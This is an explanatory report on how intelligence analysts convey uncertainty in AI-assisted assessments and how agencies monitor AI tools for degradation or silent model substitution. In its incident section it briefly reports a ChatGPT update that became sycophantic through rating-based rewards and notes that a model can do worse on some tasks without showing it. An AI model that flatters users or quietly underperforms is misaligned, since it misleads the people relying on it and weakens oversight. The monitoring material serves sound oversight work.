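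Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 809 members of the public, mostly from English-speaking countries, what the American terms meant to them. On average, they put "likely" at 75% and "unlikely" at 22%. At the example site, a flag from a working tool raises the analyst's estimate from 30% ("unlikely") to 63% ("likely"), an increase of 33 points. A reader with the average understanding of both words would infer an increase of 53 points, and so think the AI tool is much more informative than it is.

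People also disagreed more about what negative words meant. In the main experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers' estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". So readers may interpret "likely to be inactive" more consistently than "unlikely to be active", at least when the sentence has no number.

### Printing numbers beside the words

Most services publish their scale in a table and expect readers to consult it. In that main experiment, 924 people read eight sentences from American intelligence reports and estimated the lowest, highest and most probable figure the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words, a second could open the official table through a link, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the probability phrase, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

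| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with the link ever opened the table, and they usually opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Printing the range in brackets in the sentence worked much better because readers couldn't avoid seeing it. Even so, 18% of best estimates in that group fell outside the range.

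The overlap figures understate agreement. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between the two ranges by the total span they covered, so a reader who takes "likely" (55% to 80%) to mean 60% to 70% scores only 10/25, or 40%, even though that reading falls entirely within the scale's range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed the data with a measure that doesn't lower the score for this kind of precision, and still found the differences between formats.

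Readers can misunderstand probability words even when they have just seen the scale that defines them. In a test of NATO's scale, where "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%, 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States saw the scale and then a forecast about civilians caught in a crisis. When the forecast used only a word, the median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". When it gave the range, readers clearly told the two apart. Adding the word to the range did not measurably improve their understanding of the probability.

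The collapse to 50% probably overstates the problem, because the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive (or die), and some people may have just repeated the "half". When the researchers removed everyone who answered about 50%, the advantage of numbers became much smaller but didn't disappear.

A service that insists on expressing uncertainty in words rather than numbers could change the words' official definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already give the phrases, and these scales communicated uncertainty better than the official ones. This reduces the mismatch between official and understood meanings, but no scale can match every reader when readers interpret the same phrase differently.

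### Do numbers suggest false precision?

Dhami describes the objections to numerical probabilities that Alan Barnes met in a Canadian intelligence unit. Analysts thought the numbers were hard to calculate for one-off events and would give readers a false sense of precision. They also worried that managers would use the numbers to score them. But being able to score forecasts is a point in favour of numbers, since nobody can tell whether an analyst is well calibrated from forecasts worded as "possible".

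A more serious concern is that numbers might make the analyst seem more precise to readers. The NATO test offers some evidence against this. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probability the analyst might have had in mind, and their ranges were about 32 percentage points wide on average. Those who saw numbers did not give significantly narrower ranges than those who saw only words. But the numbers in that test were themselves ranges 30 points wide, and a single figure might have a different effect.

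From 2004 to 2011, Barnes's unit printed numerical probabilities beside its verbal ones, for example "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes reported that staff resisted the numbers at first, got used to them, and then paid more attention to the estimates. This account comes from the person who promoted the change, but it shows that a working unit could use numbers for years.

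Printing a numerical range in brackets can also suggest false precision. The American scale defines "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%. If an analyst prints that range beside the judgement about the site, a reader may think the analyst knows the chance to within ten points. But the range only defines the phrase, and a retest of the tool could move the analyst's estimate to 63% or 46%. It would be more honest to print the analyst's own figures, rounded to show how rough they are.

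Some readers will struggle however uncertainty is stated. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence given to the Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had difficulty with statistics and graphs. Using words instead may not help such readers. Less numerate participants in the NATO test strayed further from the scale's intended meanings, although that result combines words and numbers.

### Confusing likelihood with confidence

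A reader can misread "likely, with low confidence" in at least two ways. They can take low confidence to lower the probability, and think the event has perhaps a 45% chance. Or they can ignore the low confidence, and so miss a reason to wait or find out more.

*Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) tested whether readers avoid these mistakes. In the first two experiments, which had 275 and 796 participants, people read about three overseas military operations, estimated the probabilities the analysts meant, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw only phrases for likelihood and confidence. Others also saw a standard scale, a scale whose ranges changed with the confidence level, or a range adjusted for confidence within the sentence.

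Providing the scale or printing the range improved people's understanding of likelihood but not of confidence. Neither the width of their estimated ranges nor their decisions about the operations properly reflected whether confidence was high or low. This is disappointing because Duke had designed the revised ranges specifically to convey confidence.

Explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty was more promising. In a third experiment, with 510 people, approval of the operation corresponded better to the confidence level when readers were given this explanation. This single result needs repeating, ideally with officials, but it fits the model sentence from the US National Intelligence University (NIU), in which "because" immediately follows "moderate confidence in this judgment". For the site, "low confidence because haze may have degraded the tool" gives a minister a reason to wait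 for the retest. "Low confidence" alone could equally mean that the agent is unreliable or that the owners change their plans every week, and waiting might not help with either.

Analysts share the blame for the confusion. Dhami cites a review of 379 declassified American intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994, which found that their writers had also mixed up likelihood and confidence.

### Shading and thickness

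Analysts could also show uncertainty with pictures instead of words or numbers, such as a faint line between two people for a weak link and a dark line for a strong one. In the Dutch experiment, Dhami and colleagues compared phrases with line darkness and line thickness. They measured sensitivity as how much readers' estimates rose for each one-point rise in the probability the analyst meant, so a perfect score was 1. They also repeated four of the links to see whether readers gave the same answer twice.

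| | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Same answer on repeat | 84% | 63% | 54% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest reader | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |

Words did better than thickness on the first two measures. The differences between words and darkness could have been due to chance, as could those in the last row. The comparison put the pictures at some disadvantage, because nobody told participants which direction meant "more probable". Most guessed that darker or thicker meant more probable, but 19% read darkness the opposite way. A legend would presumably fix that, though people might still disagree about how high a probability a given grey represents.

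Shades of grey therefore seem acceptable for a quick overview of many links, provided the chart has a legend and also gives numbers for the important links. This does not justify using them in place of a written judgement.

### How senior officials reacted to an AI finding

All of these experiments used members of the public, analysts or cadets. There is much less evidence on the people who receive assessments. On 24 January 2024, Hughes and colleagues ran an exercise with 16 senior British officials from several departments and agencies. The officials had to respond to an invented threat to an election, using assessments based partly on the output of a fictional but technically plausible AI classifier.

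The officials gave the AI-enriched findings much more scrutiny than officials normally give other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret and wanted other evidence to support its findings. A minority asked how the model had been trained and tested and where it had been used before. The officials generally thought such a finding could justify further investigation but not, by itself, high-stakes action.

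They also trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. That seems sensible, because a unit can test the site tool's claim that a site is active against past cases, but it will rarely have known answers for why the owners restarted work. This greater trust could still mislead an official who is less cautious about an identified event when haze obscures the camera's view.

Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, and the others could not follow parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Even a perfectly calibrated assessment can fail to help this reader, who may defer to whichever colleague sounds most comfortable with the vocabulary. The group considered it essential to have an expert in the room. This helps with technical questions but also gives that expert a great deal of influence.

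One afternoon with 16 people is too little evidence for firm conclusions about ministers. The officials talked as a group, so their opinions were not independent. They also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. No second group received the same finding from a human source, so it is unclear how much of the extra scrutiny was due to the AI label and how much to the unfamiliar case. The exercise is also nearly three years old, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar. If that has happened, over-trust may now be the bigger worry.

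### How a caveat disappears on its way up

Often the decision-maker never sees the analyst's wording. A desk officer condenses the assessment, a private office condenses it again, and an AI tool may do either job. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) theorises that assumptions, doubts, dissent and conditions can weaken or vanish as one document turns into the next, a process Hill calls "qualification attrition". This can leave a "formation–authorisation gap" between what a person needs to know to approve a decision soundly and what that person can still find, understand and question.

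Suppose the analyst's assessment of the site passes through three summaries.

| Version | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | There is a roughly even chance that the site is active. We have low confidence because this depends on an AI tool that haze may have degraded. Without the tool, we would judge activity unlikely. A retest is due next week. | – |
| First summary, for the department | There is a roughly even chance that the site is active. Confidence is low because haze may have affected the AI tool. | The judgement without the tool, and the retest |
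| Second summary, for the private office | Imagery suggests the site may be active (low confidence). | The probability, the AI tool and the haze |
| Third summary, for the minister | Imagery indicates activity at the site. | All remaining doubt |

Each editor made a cut that many people would accept. The first kept the probability and the reason for doubt, the second removed a technical detail that the minister might not follow, and the third removed a "may" and a bracket. As a result, the minister has a finding that nobody in the chain believed, and no way to learn that a test next week could overturn it.

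Length alone doesn't explain the loss. "The site has an even chance of being active, pending a retest of the AI tool" would fit almost anywhere the third summary does, and it keeps the two facts the minister most needs. Hill likewise says that a very short summary can preserve the conditions that matter and that a long report can bury them.

Hill presents this as a theory and a research agenda, and has not tested it. The theory is plausible, and the British dossier of 2002, which left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings, looks like an example. People trimmed caveats long before AI, but Hill argues that AI could make the problem worse by producing more intermediate summaries, faster, each of which looks complete. Researchers could test the theory by keeping the analysis the same and varying only whether its caveats reach the decision-maker, or by following real drafts and recording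 where each caveat drops out. Hill accepts that the theory would lose much of its value if the gap predicted nothing that the quality of the original analysis didn't already predict. An agency could learn something sooner by tracing ten of its own findings from the first assessment to the final briefing.

### Choosing the wording and layout

The experiments support putting a number in the sentence, and they give some support to stating the reason for the confidence rating. An American analyst could revise the statement about the site like this:

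> There is a roughly even chance (about 50%) that the site is active. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on an AI tool that haze may have degraded. If the tool works as tested, the chance is about 60%. If haze has doubled the tool's false alarms, the chance is about 45%. Without the tool, we would put the chance at 30%. The tool is due to be retested next week.

The figures are rounded because "about 53%" would look too exact. Anyone who has to shorten this should keep the first two sentences and the retest. The analyst can also write the one-line version, so that the private office doesn't have to invent it. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* similarly advises planning for how others will pass a message on. It also cites research suggesting that openness about uncertainty doesn't undermine trust, which may reassure an analyst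 who fears losing the minister's attention by admitting that a tool is faulty.

Other common practices are based mainly on habit. Services print the scale in a separate table, although about half of readers given a link to one never opened it. They rate confidence as "low", "moderate" or "high" without giving a reason, and readers in Duke's experiments could not interpret such ratings. British analysts use "realistic possibility" for probabilities below 50%, but the Dutch readers typically took it to mean more than 50%. The American rule of stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences may well help, but none of these experiments tested it.

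The technical annexes and expert briefings that Hughes and colleagues recommended both seem sensible, but the exercise did not compare officials who had them with officials who didn't. A unit could easily check its own layout by giving a draft to five people who work for the minister and asking each for the chance that the site is active, the main reason for doubt and what would change the judgement. If they give five different probabilities, or nobody mentions the tool, the draft needs rewriting.

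## Detecting that a tool has degraded

An analyst can warn readers about a degraded tool only if someone has noticed that it degraded. Hughes and colleagues therefore call for continuous monitoring of AI systems used in intelligence analysis. The most direct method is to keep testing. Each week the site unit picks 50 of the tool's outputs at random, works out which were right, and compares the number of errors with the baseline test. Some outputs can't be checked for months, so the unit also needs warning signs that don't depend on knowing whether the outputs were right.

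### Weekly checks and false alarms

The site tool was wrong about 20% of the sites in its baseline test, so if it still works as tested, it should average 10 errors in each week's 50 outputs. Chance will often make the weekly count 7 or 13 instead. A control chart plots the count over time and marks a limit beyond which chance is an unlikely explanation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends these charts to hospitals that use AI, because staff need to tell whether a drop in performance is ordinary variation or a real fault.

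Suppose the unit sets its limit at 16 errors a week. A healthy tool reaches that limit in about 3% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.97⁵², or about 80%.

Suppose haze doubles the share of inactive sites that the tool wrongly flags, from 20% to 40%. With 30% of sites active, the overall error rate rises to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%. The tool then makes an average of 17 errors a week, and each weekly check has about a two-in-three chance of catching the fault. A smaller fault that raised the error rate to 26% would set off the alarm in only about one week in five.

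The limit also depends on an uncertain baseline. The tool made 40 errors on 200 sites, so its true error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 26%. If the rate is 25%, a tool that has not degraded will still reach 16 errors about one week in six, and analysts will soon learn to ignore the alarm. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) similarly warns that in hospitals, a chart's results depend strongly on the normal failure rate and the number of cases.

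A single error count can miss important changes. If the unit moved all its work to the quiet region, where only 5% of sites are active, the tool would still misjudge 20% of sites, so no alarm would sound, but the share of its flags that were right would fall from 63% to 17%. The unit should therefore count errors among flagged and unflagged sites separately.

It should also keep separate counts for any group of images that might fail alone, such as those from a new satellite. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on partly simulated data with a mild fault confined to one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the fault, but a monitor that pooled all the topics never did, even when it used resource-intensive checks on 30% of the items. However, each separate count rests on fewer cases, and keeping more counts creates more chances of a false alarm.

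### Adding up small excesses

A weekly limit treats 15 errors in each of six successive weeks as six normal weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward instead. The unit chooses a reference value between the healthy average of 10 and the faulty average of 17, say 13, and updates a running total each week:

new total = old total + errors this week − 13, or zero if the result is negative.

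The alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. If the weekly errors are 12, 15, 14, 15, 15 and 15, the total runs 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, so the alarm sounds in the sixth week, although no single week reached 16 errors.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average wait if errors rise to 34% | Average wait if errors rise to 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 errors in one week | 80% | 1.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
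| 19 errors in one week | 12% | 3 weeks | 24 weeks |
| CUSUM total of 8 | 7% | 2.6 weeks | 13 weeks |

The lower weekly limit catches faults soonest, but only because it triggers so often. Raising the limit to 19 removes most of the false alarms but makes it slow to catch small faults. The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the limit of 19 and catches both faults sooner.

Whoever sets up a CUSUM chart has to decide how large a fault it should detect. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, designed one for maternity wards to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would score poorly on a standard health check. The site unit's chart is designed to detect a larger fault, one that roughly doubles the odds of an error. If a smaller fault would do serious harm, the unit should lower the reference value and either accept more false alarms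 or check more outputs.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

Many teams rerun an ordinary significance test whenever new results arrive. Such a test limits false alarms to 5% only if the team chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a team that tests daily at the 5% level will almost certainly get false alarms within a year. Li repeated an ordinary test after every new observation on data in which nothing changed, and got a false alarm in 75% of the runs. When the data did change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

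Newer tests keep their limit on false alarms however often anyone checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that the tool is healthy. The unit starts with one point, then multiplies its points by 1.7 for each wrong output and by 0.825 for each right one. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 34% error rate divided by its probability at the healthy rate of 20% (34/20 and 66/80). If the tool is healthy, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 0.825 = 1, so the unit can expect no gain. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, implies that a bet with no expected gain has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its stake. If the unit raises the alarm at 20 points, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the tool's whole life.

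A week with 17 errors multiplies the points by about 14, so two such weeks in a row are more than enough to show a fault. But a normal week with 10 errors cuts the points to about 9% of their previous value. After ten healthy weeks almost no points remain, and a new fault would take months to show. Farran solves this by starting a new bet at every observation and giving each one a smaller share of the original point than the last. If the unit started one bet a week with Farran's weights, the bet from week 40 would begin with 1/1,640 of a point. It would have to grow about 33,000-fold, which takes about four weeks at a 34% error rate.

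That is slower than the CUSUM, which has no guarantee covering the tool's whole life and will eventually give a false alarm. For a unit that makes 50 checks a week, the CUSUM seems good enough. The stronger guarantee matters more when software runs a check every hour and wakes someone up. Farran's own method looks for changes in calibration rather than accuracy. In 10,000 simulated runs for each kind of change, it detected about as many changes as the best existing detectors, but took much longer when only part of the data was affected.

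### Watching a tool without the answers

When answers are late, the unit can still compare new inputs with old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a method for medical scans. Software turns each image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list lies from the average of the training images. It marks an image as unfamiliar if the distance falls more than three standard deviations from the training average. The site unit may need only a much simpler measure, such as the share of images that are hazy. If that share is usually 20% and rises to half this week, the unit can see the change without knowing the true status of any site.

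The unit can also monitor the tool's output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CUSUM charts that tracked how often AI tools reported each finding in chest X-rays and signalled when a tool began to report one too often or too rarely. The charts adjusted only for patients' age and sex, so a different mix of patients could also have triggered a signal. This problem is worse in intelligence work, where analysts are looking for changes in the world. The table shows what the site unit might see in a week with 200 sites.

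| What has happened | Hazy images | Flags | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 76 | 40 |
| Haze has doubled the rate of wrong flags | 100 | 104 | 68 |
| The share of active sites has risen from 30% to 53% | 40 | 104 | 40 |
| Owners work at night, and the tool misses 60% of active sites instead of 20% | 40 | 52 | 64 |
| The share of active sites has fallen to 10% | 40 | 52 | 40 |

The unit can fill in the first two columns of numbers without knowing the correct answers, and those columns are enough to suggest haze as the cause in the second row. But the last two rows look identical, although in one the tool has failed and in the other it has correctly detected a real decline in activity. Comparing inputs can't reveal that owners now work at night, because this changes what an image means rather than how it looks. The unit can tell the two cases apart only by checking some sites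 against other evidence.

A change in a tool's confidence or refusal rate is worth investigating, but the change alone is not enough to identify the cause. A language model that suddenly answers "insufficient evidence" twice as often may have received worse reports, or its supplier may have changed its instructions. A steady rate is less informative, because a tool can stay confident while its accuracy falls.

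Some monitoring software also estimates accuracy from confidence. In the baseline test, the site tool's flags marked 90% were right 70% of the time, and those marked 60% were right 56% of the time. If a later week brings 20 flags marked 90% and 56 marked 60%, the unit would expect about 45 of the 76 to be right, or 59%, compared with 63% in the test. *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift* (Víquez Segura, 2023) examines estimates of this kind for cases where the inputs have changed but their relation to the right answer has not. If haze means that flags marked 90% are now right only half the time, that drop will not change the estimate, which still uses the 70% from the baseline test.

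Many changes in the inputs are also harmless. A new camera may make every image slightly bluer without causing any more errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test designed to alert only when a change makes the model's errors worse. That would save a unit many pointless investigations, but because the test doesn't use the correct answers, it has to rely on assumptions about how inputs and errors are related. It is safest to use all these signals to decide where to use the available checks. Checking even 10 randomly chosen sites a week would give the unit some chance of catching the failure in the fourth row.

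### Reference questions

When errors rise, the unit needs to know whether the tool or the material has changed. A fixed set of reference questions with known answers can show which. Li developed a version for companies that use one AI model to mark another's work. If the marks fall, the product may have got worse or the marking model may have changed. Li had the marking model repeatedly mark a fixed set of items that people had already marked. Since those items never change, any change in their marks must come from the marking model.

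The method detected a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs, and never identified the product as the cause. Li also gave the marking model stricter instructions, which made the product look worse. The method identified the marking model as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second set of data where the stricter instructions had a larger effect. The unit has to ask its reference questions often, or the main alarm will sound first and people will look for the fault in the wrong place.

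For the site unit, 40 past images would be a reasonable reference set to start with. If errors rise on new images but results on the reference images stay the same, the incoming material or its meaning has changed. If the reference results also change, the tool has changed. A simple classifier running on the unit's own computers should give the same image the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so even one clearly different score is a reason to investigate. A language model's answers vary, so the unit has to ask each question several times and compare the mix of answers.

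Borderline cases are useful reference questions because they can reveal small changes in a tool. A slightly altered tool will still recognise a plant with forty lorries outside, but it may classify an image it used to score at 52% differently. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies this idea to language models, using prompts for which the model finds two or more continuations almost equally likely. A set of only borderline cases would exaggerate how much a change matters, so the unit should also include ordinary ones.

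### Checking that an outside company still serves the same model

An agency that runs a model on its own computers can check whether the model file has changed by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one recorded at the baseline test. If an outside company runs the model, the agency sees only the model's name and can't make this check.

Version labels are less reliable than they appear. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined a code that OpenAI attached to answers to identify the system that had produced them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even the names containing a date, which users take to mean a frozen version. OpenAI has since marked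 the feature as obsolete.

A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored one of the same dated models, released in August 2024, from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its behaviour (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 codes for it. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many of the codes reflect harmless differences between machines, so an alarm for every new code would be useless.

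Testing the model's behaviour is more informative. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to possible first tokens of the reply. The method averages each token's probability in each of two periods and measures the gap between the averages. It then pools the results, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split produces a gap at least as large. If that almost never happens, the model has probably changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single small step of extra training. At the prices the researchers used, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

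The researchers then checked 189 services from 10 companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. None were in the 19 OpenAI services. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because two of the companies they asked did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the services available through a popular gateway provided the probabilities this method needs, so most users would need another method.

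*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects changes in a model using only the text of its replies. Every few hours, the system sends the model 800 very short requests and compares the mix of answers with an earlier mix. When the researchers changed the model, its version, its compression or the software that ran it, the system detected the change at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change to the setting that controls randomness. In December 2025, the system also raised an alarm about the company Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware provider.

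Their results also show how much the choice of supplier can matter. In November 2025 they compared companies offering the same Chinese model, Kimi K2. The service from Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while another company's service triggered an alarm at nearly every check.

Resellers may also substitute a cheaper model under the same name to increase their profit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the tester can compare the pattern of choices with that of the original developer's service. Using five such questions and 250 requests, the method detected most substitutions among 16 models and cost less than five cents per test. However, an honest service could also fail if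 its settings had been changed.

None of these tests can show whether the model got worse at the unit's task, and a replacement may even be better. James Zou, who co-wrote a 2023 study of changes in ChatGPT, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. A detected change is therefore a reason to repeat the baseline test.

A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger protection, in which secure hardware signs each answer with proof of the exact model and settings that produced it. The method requires the supplier's cooperation and equipment that is not yet deployed at commercial scale. An intelligence service is better placed than most customers to demand this protection in a contract, or at least notice of every change.

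### Faults that reached users

Several of the best-documented failures came from companies that test their models heavily. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

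OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests missed the sycophancy in a ChatGPT update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users went well, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand, so analysts using ChatGPT when the update went out had no warning that the chatbot might agree more readily with a weak hypothesis.

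Faults in the systems that serve a model can be harder to detect because they affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third occasionally discarded the most probable next word.

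Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Its own tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September and marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

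A weekly check of 50 outputs would probably have missed the first fault for most of August. With 0.8% of requests affected, the check would have included fewer than one affected output a week on average. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, the error rate would have risen only from 20% to 20.6%. But the system tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so one analyst could have received many affected answers in an afternoon while the unit's chart looked normal. The fault was rarer on other routes, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and affecting almost none on Google's.

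Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code and two related products also declined in quality in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes.

| Began | Change | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default level of reasoning lowered to save time | Less capable answers | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a long pause | Forgetful, repetitive work | 10 April |
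| 16 April | New instruction to keep answers short | One test score fell by 3% | 20 April |

The company told users about the first change in the product, but most of them kept the new default. The other two passed its internal tests. Many of its staff used a different version of the software, and the bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Customers who connected their own software directly to the model were unaffected. An intelligence unit therefore has good reason to run reference questions through the same interface, account and settings that its analysts use.

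Someone may also alter a model's instructions without permission. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the Grok chatbot with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

A model's performance can also vary between tasks without any update or fault. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a model can do worse work on some tasks with no indication of this in its output. Reference questions should therefore resemble the unit's real tasks in subject and wording, since good results on neutral exercises may not carry over to those tasks.

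### Do 91% of models degrade?

Hughes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of models get worse over time, but it comes from a study of something quite different from these cases. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard kinds of small statistical model on 32 sets of dated records, making 128 combinations of model and data. The models predicted the next day's weather, delays at hospital clinics, flight delays and share prices.

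They ran 20,000 simulations for each combination. In each one, they trained the model on one year of records, left it unchanged, and then measured its error on records from a randomly chosen later date. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. That figure is a share of laboratory combinations, not of AI products in use, and it doesn't measure how much worse the models got or how fast.

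Drift in the data explains only part of this result. Vela and colleagues chose records with no abrupt changes, and some models stayed accurate even though their data drifted. On one set of records, a small neural network worked well for a year and then failed badly, while a simpler model trained on the same records stayed accurate. They concluded that the type of model and its settings matter as much as the data, and that drift in the data is a poor trigger for retraining.

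The study included no language models, and its figure doesn't carry over to them directly. A model that predicts tomorrow's share price from last year's pattern depends on that pattern continuing, while a language model that translates an intercept depends on word meanings, which change slowly. The language model will gradually fall behind on recent events, but a search function or fresh documents can make up for much of that. The cases from 2025 and 2026 were caused by changes the suppliers made, not by the models aging.

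The study is more relevant to the site tool, which learned from past images and receives no further training, but 91% is still not the probability that the tool will fail. The more useful finding is that accuracy can hold steady for a long time and then collapse with no visible change in the inputs, which is a strong reason to check some answers every week. Vela and colleagues also found models whose typical error barely changed while their worst errors grew, so the unit should track how severe the tool's errors are as well as how many it makes.

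### What analysts notice first

In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. The first signs are often oddities rather than clear errors. An answer may contain a foreign character or come back much faster and shorter than usual. The model may stop following an instruction from ten minutes earlier, repeat a completed step, or start praising ideas it used to question. With a classifier, an analyst may notice a run of flags on sites that look alike, or a different result for an image the tool has already classified.

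Impressions like these are easy to dismiss, but they also influence other people. Once one analyst says that the tool has got worse, colleagues will start to notice ordinary mistakes. A log helps only if it records how much the analyst used the tool as well as what went wrong. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, had kept complete records and could analyse 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 actions by the model. According to InfoQ (2026), her analysis showed that Claude had gone from researching a problem first to editing straight away. The symptoms closely matched the faults that Anthropic later described, although its account did not confirm everything in her analysis.

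Software should save the prompt, the input, the full output, the time, the settings and any version label automatically, because nobody will copy all that by hand on a busy day. The analyst then needs to add only a line or two:

> 14 January, 10:40. The tool flagged the yard as active at 90%, but haze hides it. I ran it again and got the same result. This is the third such case in the 31 outputs I used this week.

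The note records what looked wrong, whether it happened again and how many outputs the analyst used. Three odd cases in 31 might be nothing, but if four analysts make similar notes in the same week, the unit has good reason to run its reference questions that day instead of waiting for the weekly check. The unit should keep these notes separate from the random sample of 50. Analysts write down what seems odd to them, so adding those cases to the count would make a working tool look faulty.

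## Suspending a tool, correcting past reports and restoring it

When a check suggests that a tool has degraded, the unit has to decide what analysts can still do with its output. Switching the tool off is one option, but that can do more harm than a mild fault. The unit also has to find out which of its published reports relied on the tool, and later decide whether to restore it.

### Four levels of response

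The site unit could write its plan on one page before it starts using the tool. The numbers below suit a unit that checks 50 outputs a week and keeps a set of reference images.

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checking | 16 errors in a weekly check, or odd results noted by four analysts in one week | Team leader on duty | 1 week |
| Leads only | CUSUM total of 8, changed results on the reference images, or a new model version | Head of the unit | 2 weeks |
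| Suspension | 28 errors in an extra check of 100 outputs, or signs of tampering | Head of the unit | 8 weeks |
| Withdrawal | No successful retest by the end of the suspension | The agency's chief AI officer | Permanent |

During extra checking, the team doubles its weekly sample and a second analyst re-examines every decisive flag. At the next level, analysts can still use a flag to decide where to look, but nobody can cite it as evidence in an assessment. Under suspension, the software keeps running so that the unit can test it, but analysts don't see its labels. After withdrawal, the agency treats any later version as a new tool.

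The time limits stop a temporary measure from lasting for years. When a limit runs out, the tool moves to the next level unless the responsible person signs a note explaining why it should stay where it is or move back. Any analyst should be able to ask for a stricter level, because a written plan won't cover every fault.

The main reason to set the triggers in advance is that a tool often fails when people most want to use it. A minister may be waiting for an answer, and the manager who bought the tool may have promised savings. It is then easy to dismiss 17 errors as an unlucky week. Good test results likewise outweighed some testers' doubts when OpenAI released its sycophantic ChatGPT update. A written trigger also lets a junior officer on a night shift act without having to win an argument.

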